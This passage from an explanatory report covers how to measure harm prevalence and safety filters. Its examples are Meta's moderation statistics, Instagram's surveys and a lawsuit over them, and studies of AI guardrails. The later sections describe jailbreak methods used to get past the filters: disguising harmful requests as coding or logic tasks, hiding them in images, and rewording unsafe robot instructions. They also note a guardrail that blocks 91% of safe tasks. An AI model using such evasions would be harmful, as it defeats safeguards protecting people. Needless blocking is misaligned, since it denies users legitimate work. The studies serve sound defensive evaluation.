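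A policy change can also make prevalence hard to interpret. After loosening its rules in January 2025, Meta said that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States while prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views broke the old rules and the new rules allow 3 of those. If users' posts don't change, measured prevalence falls to 7. If it stays at 10 and the newly allowed posts still get 3 views, then 13 of every 10,000 views would have broken the old rules. Meta could separate the effect of the new rules from changes in what users see by having reviewers label one sample of views under both policies.

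Campaign groups surveyed users after the same change. eNCA reports that 92% of respondents were concerned about an increase in harmful content and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves freely. These answers are evidence of how respondents felt, but they can't show how much exposure to harmful content rose without an earlier survey or a group that the change didn't affect.

### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

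Instagram ran a better-designed survey in the summer of 2021. The results are in an internal slide deck from Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit. The researchers drew a random sample of users and asked each person about five issues, chosen at random from a list of 22. Overall, 51.6% had experienced at least one of their five issues in the previous seven days. The share was 57.3% among 16- and 17-year-olds, and 31.2% among people aged 45 and over.

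The 51.6% is not a rate of serious harm, because the list included too many advertisements, an app that froze, and a feeling that not enough people saw one's posts, as well as unwanted sexual advances, bullying and self-harm. But nobody answered questions about all 22 issues, so the share who had experienced at least one of them was presumably higher than 51.6%.

Results for single issues are more informative. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys. A holiday photograph can do that without breaking any rule, so even perfect enforcement of Meta's policies would leave most of this problem in place.

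Instagram also asked the same survey questions of a comparison group, known as a *holdout*, from which it had withheld its recent well-being changes. According to the deck, without a control group "it's impossible to determine causality from our other signals". The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point, and compared the groups only on issues that a team was actively working on.

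Three differences were statistically significant, even after a correction for testing many issues at once. Users with the changes were less likely to report seeing violent or disturbing images that bothered them, and less likely to report difficulty posting. They were more likely to report concerns about how Instagram might use their data.

The changes seem to have helped with violent images, but the survey found no clear improvement on the other kinds of harmful content it compared. The changes may still have affected those, because a survey this size could miss a reduction of less than one percentage point. If 5% of users experience a problem, a one-point reduction would eliminate a fifth of the cases.

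The marketplace would face the same difficulty. Suppose 150 of 10,000 buyers without the filter lose money, compared with 120 of 10,000 with it. The filter seems to prevent a fifth of losses, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1% increase to a 41% reduction. With 40,000 buyers in each group and the same loss rates, the interval would run from a 9% to a 31% reduction.

A holdout also can't measure the effect of removing posts, because when Meta takes down a post, people in both groups stop seeing it. If a filter discourages swindlers from using the marketplace, buyers without the filter benefit too, so the comparison understates how useful the filter is. Instagram's survey therefore tested a set of recent changes, not its moderation as a whole.

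### Whether low violation rates misled the public

In October 2023 a group of US states sued Meta, alleging among other things that its enforcement reports gave a false impression of safety. In the complaint's main example, quoted by Social Media Today, Meta had reported that only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 content views contained hate speech. But in an internal survey called TRIPS, an average of 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported witnessing hate speech or discrimination.

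These figures look contradictory, but one is a share of views and the other is a share of people. If a proportion p of views contain hate speech and a user's views are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n views is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, this reaches 19.3% after about 214 views, or about 31 views a day for a week. It reaches Facebook's 17.6% after about 194 views. Different denominators alone could therefore produce a gap of this size. Social Media Today quotes a per-view rate, although it suggests that Meta gets this low rate by dividing a small number of reports by its massive user base.

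The calculation shows only that both figures could be right. Real views aren't independent, because some people follow accounts that post a lot of hateful content and others never come across any. If a tenth of users received all the hate speech, no more than 10% could see it, however many posts they viewed. The number of views matters too. At 1,000 independent views a week, 63% of users would see hate speech at least once, far more than reported seeing it. Meta could settle the question by having reviewers label everything a random sample of users saw in a week and publishing the share who saw at least one violation.

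Even with the same denominator, the two measures would count different things. Meta's policy defined hate speech as attacks such as dehumanising language, claims of inferiority, calls for exclusion and slurs. In its 2021 survey, which reused some TRIPS questions, Instagram asked users whether they had seen anyone discriminating against people because of their gender, religion, race, sexual orientation "or another part of their identity". Someone who saw a post mocking a regional accent could reasonably answer yes, even though the post might not break the policy.

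The measures also depend on different judges. Reviewers apply a written definition to a post, while survey respondents rely on memory and their own idea of discrimination. Users can overlook a coded slur that a reviewer would recognise, and a reviewer from another country can miss an insult that users understand.

A rate based on views of posts also leaves out harm that occurs in direct messages. Among users in the 2021 survey who reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 68.6% said they had received them there.

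Meta said that the complaint relied on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". Reuters' *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude* (2026) reports that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a March 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that the company generally does not share their results. But according to the complaint, an internal Instagram memo had called TRIPS "our north star". Both views can be reasonable, since a survey that exaggerates how many people see hate speech can still show whether the number is rising or falling.

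The hate-speech figures are therefore weak evidence that Meta undercounted violations, but better evidence that a rate per view is a poor guide to how many people are affected. If the survey is roughly right, anyone who read 0.1% as the share of users who encounter hate speech would have been wrong by a factor of nearly 200. Publishing the survey alongside the rate would have prevented that misunderstanding. No court in this case decided the legal question of whether omitting the survey was deceptive.

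The trial began on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later in a settlement worth up to $17 billion. Meta denied the allegations. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's office, lists terms that include an independent auditor and a ban on misleading statements about safety features. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the auditor reviews whether Meta implements the required changes, but that the audit does not cover the ban on misleading statements.

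The auditor will receive some performance data, such as how well the required pauses in long sessions work. The auditor could still confirm that Meta had built every required feature without learning whether teenagers had fewer bad experiences.

When Instagram announced Teen Accounts in September 2024, Meta said they were meant to "reassure parents that teens are having safe experiences". *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025), a report by Fairplay, quotes this claim and argues that Instagram fails to protect minors. An outcome audit could test the claim by asking a random sample of teenagers to share the messages and recommended posts they received in a week. Measuring the effect of Teen Accounts would also require a comparison group of similar teenagers without them. Meta planned to enrol all teenagers automatically, which leaves no such group unless some join later than others. A company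 can easily create one by choosing at random who gets a new protection first.

### Refusals that a guardrail did not cause

AI developers can run this comparison more easily, because they can send the same requests to a model with and without its filter. Without that test, they may credit the filter with refusals that came from the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted the filter's blocks and the model's refusals separately. Whenever their filter blocked a request, it returned a fixed message, and the model never received the request. They identified blocks by matching that message exactly, and used a judge model to identify refusals among the remaining answers.

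One study placed WildGuard, a text-only classifier, in front of two models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. It disguised harmful requests as coding tasks or formal logic problems, and tested 100 requests with each combination of model and disguise. It also tried hiding the request in an image.

| What the filter received | Blocks by the filter | Refusals by the model | Filter's share of refusals |
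|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in real use, because an attacker wouldn't supply the undisguised request, but it can occur in a test if the evaluator gives the filter the wrong version of the prompt. The most widely used benchmark for jailbreaks hidden in images stores both versions together without marking which is which. Zhang and colleagues checked several other sets of published code and found the same risk, but they didn't find any published results inflated by it.

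Even the filter's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm it prevented, because the model might have refused the same requests. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the filter blocked 116 of 400 disguised requests. Harmful answers fell by 59, from 207 without the filter to 148 with it, and the reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations. Only about half of the blocks therefore prevented a harmful answer, so many of the blocked requests would have failed anyway, as with Luo and colleagues' intent filter.

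A model's own refusals can hide the fact that a filter does nothing. The researchers put 100 plainly worded requests in images and sent them to InternVL3. All 100 were refused when a filter that reads images was in place, and 91 were refused with a filter that reads only text. The image-reading filter produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the text-only filter produced none of the 91, which all came from the model itself.

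Pixtral answered many more of these requests. It gave harmful answers to 60% of them without a filter, 2% with the filter that reads images, and 59% to 61% with two text-only filters. A company that tested a text-only filter with InternVL3 might see 91 refusals in 100 requests. If it then switched to Pixtral with the same filter, about 60 in 100 would get harmful answers.

### Instructions that pass and hazards that occur

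*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with a simulated household robot. The researchers used five jailbreak methods to reword 300 unsafe instructions, covering dangers such as fire, electric shock and poisoning. GPT-4o planned the robot's actions. The researchers recorded how often an instruction got past the guardrail and how often the hazard then occurred. They checked for hazards by looking at the final state of the simulated home. When they had no target state to check, they used a judge model to assess the robot's actions.

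They also gave the robot 300 safe tasks. These are the results for four of the guardrails, with the first two columns averaged over the five jailbreak methods. Llama Guard and EMBGuard checked the robot's written plan:

| Guardrail | Unsafe instructions that passed | Hazards that occurred | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
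| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | 44.4% | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, text only | 38.0% | 19.6% | 31.1% | 45.8% |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

The first row is the baseline for the others. With AgentSpec, 64% of unsafe instructions caused no hazard, but 52% caused none without any guardrail, so AgentSpec added 12 percentage points.

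RoboSafe had by far the lowest hazard rate, so an evaluation that reported only hazards would have ranked it first, but it also blocked 91% of safe instructions. A guardrail that blocked 91% of all instructions at random would let through 9% of the unsafe ones and have a hazard rate of about 4.3%, slightly lower than RoboSafe's. RoboSafe's low hazard rate is therefore not evidence that it can distinguish dangerous instructions from safe ones.

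The share of unsafe instructions that a guardrail lets through can also be a poor predictor of hazards. Another guardrail, RoboGuard, let through 82.1% of unsafe instructions, about as many as AgentSpec, but only 23.9% led to a hazard. Wang and colleagues attribute this to RoboGuard's ability to send a plan back for revision.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with their definition of a pass as an episode in which the guardrail never intervenes. If RoboGuard intervened in only 17.9% of episodes, it could have prevented hazards in at most 17.9% of them, yet the hazard rate fell by 23.9 percentage points. The same discrepancy appears with all five jailbreak methods, so it is probably not due to chance. The researchers may have counted some episodes with revised plans as passes.

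### The minimum an evaluation should report

Meta's figures and the robot tests both show that a result can be misleading without its denominator, a comparison group or the cost to harmless users. An evaluation should report at least the following for each target it makes claims about:

| | Rule-defined target | Outcome-defined target |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Policy text and version | Event, time window, and who reports or judges it |
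| **Frequency** | Violations per item or view, and the share of people who see at least one | Share of people or attempts affected |
| **Accuracy** | Precision and recall, with recall based on a random sample that includes unflagged items | Share of harmful cases the filter caught, and calibration if the system uses its scores as probabilities |
| **Comparison** | Results under the old and new policies, if the policy changed | Rate of harm with and without the filter, with a confidence interval for the difference |
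| **Label quality** | Agreement between labellers, and the error rate in a checked sample | Share of outcomes missing because the filter blocked the item, and the method used to estimate them |
| **Cost** | Share of permitted items that the filter blocks | Share of harmless users or tasks that still succeed, with and without the filter |
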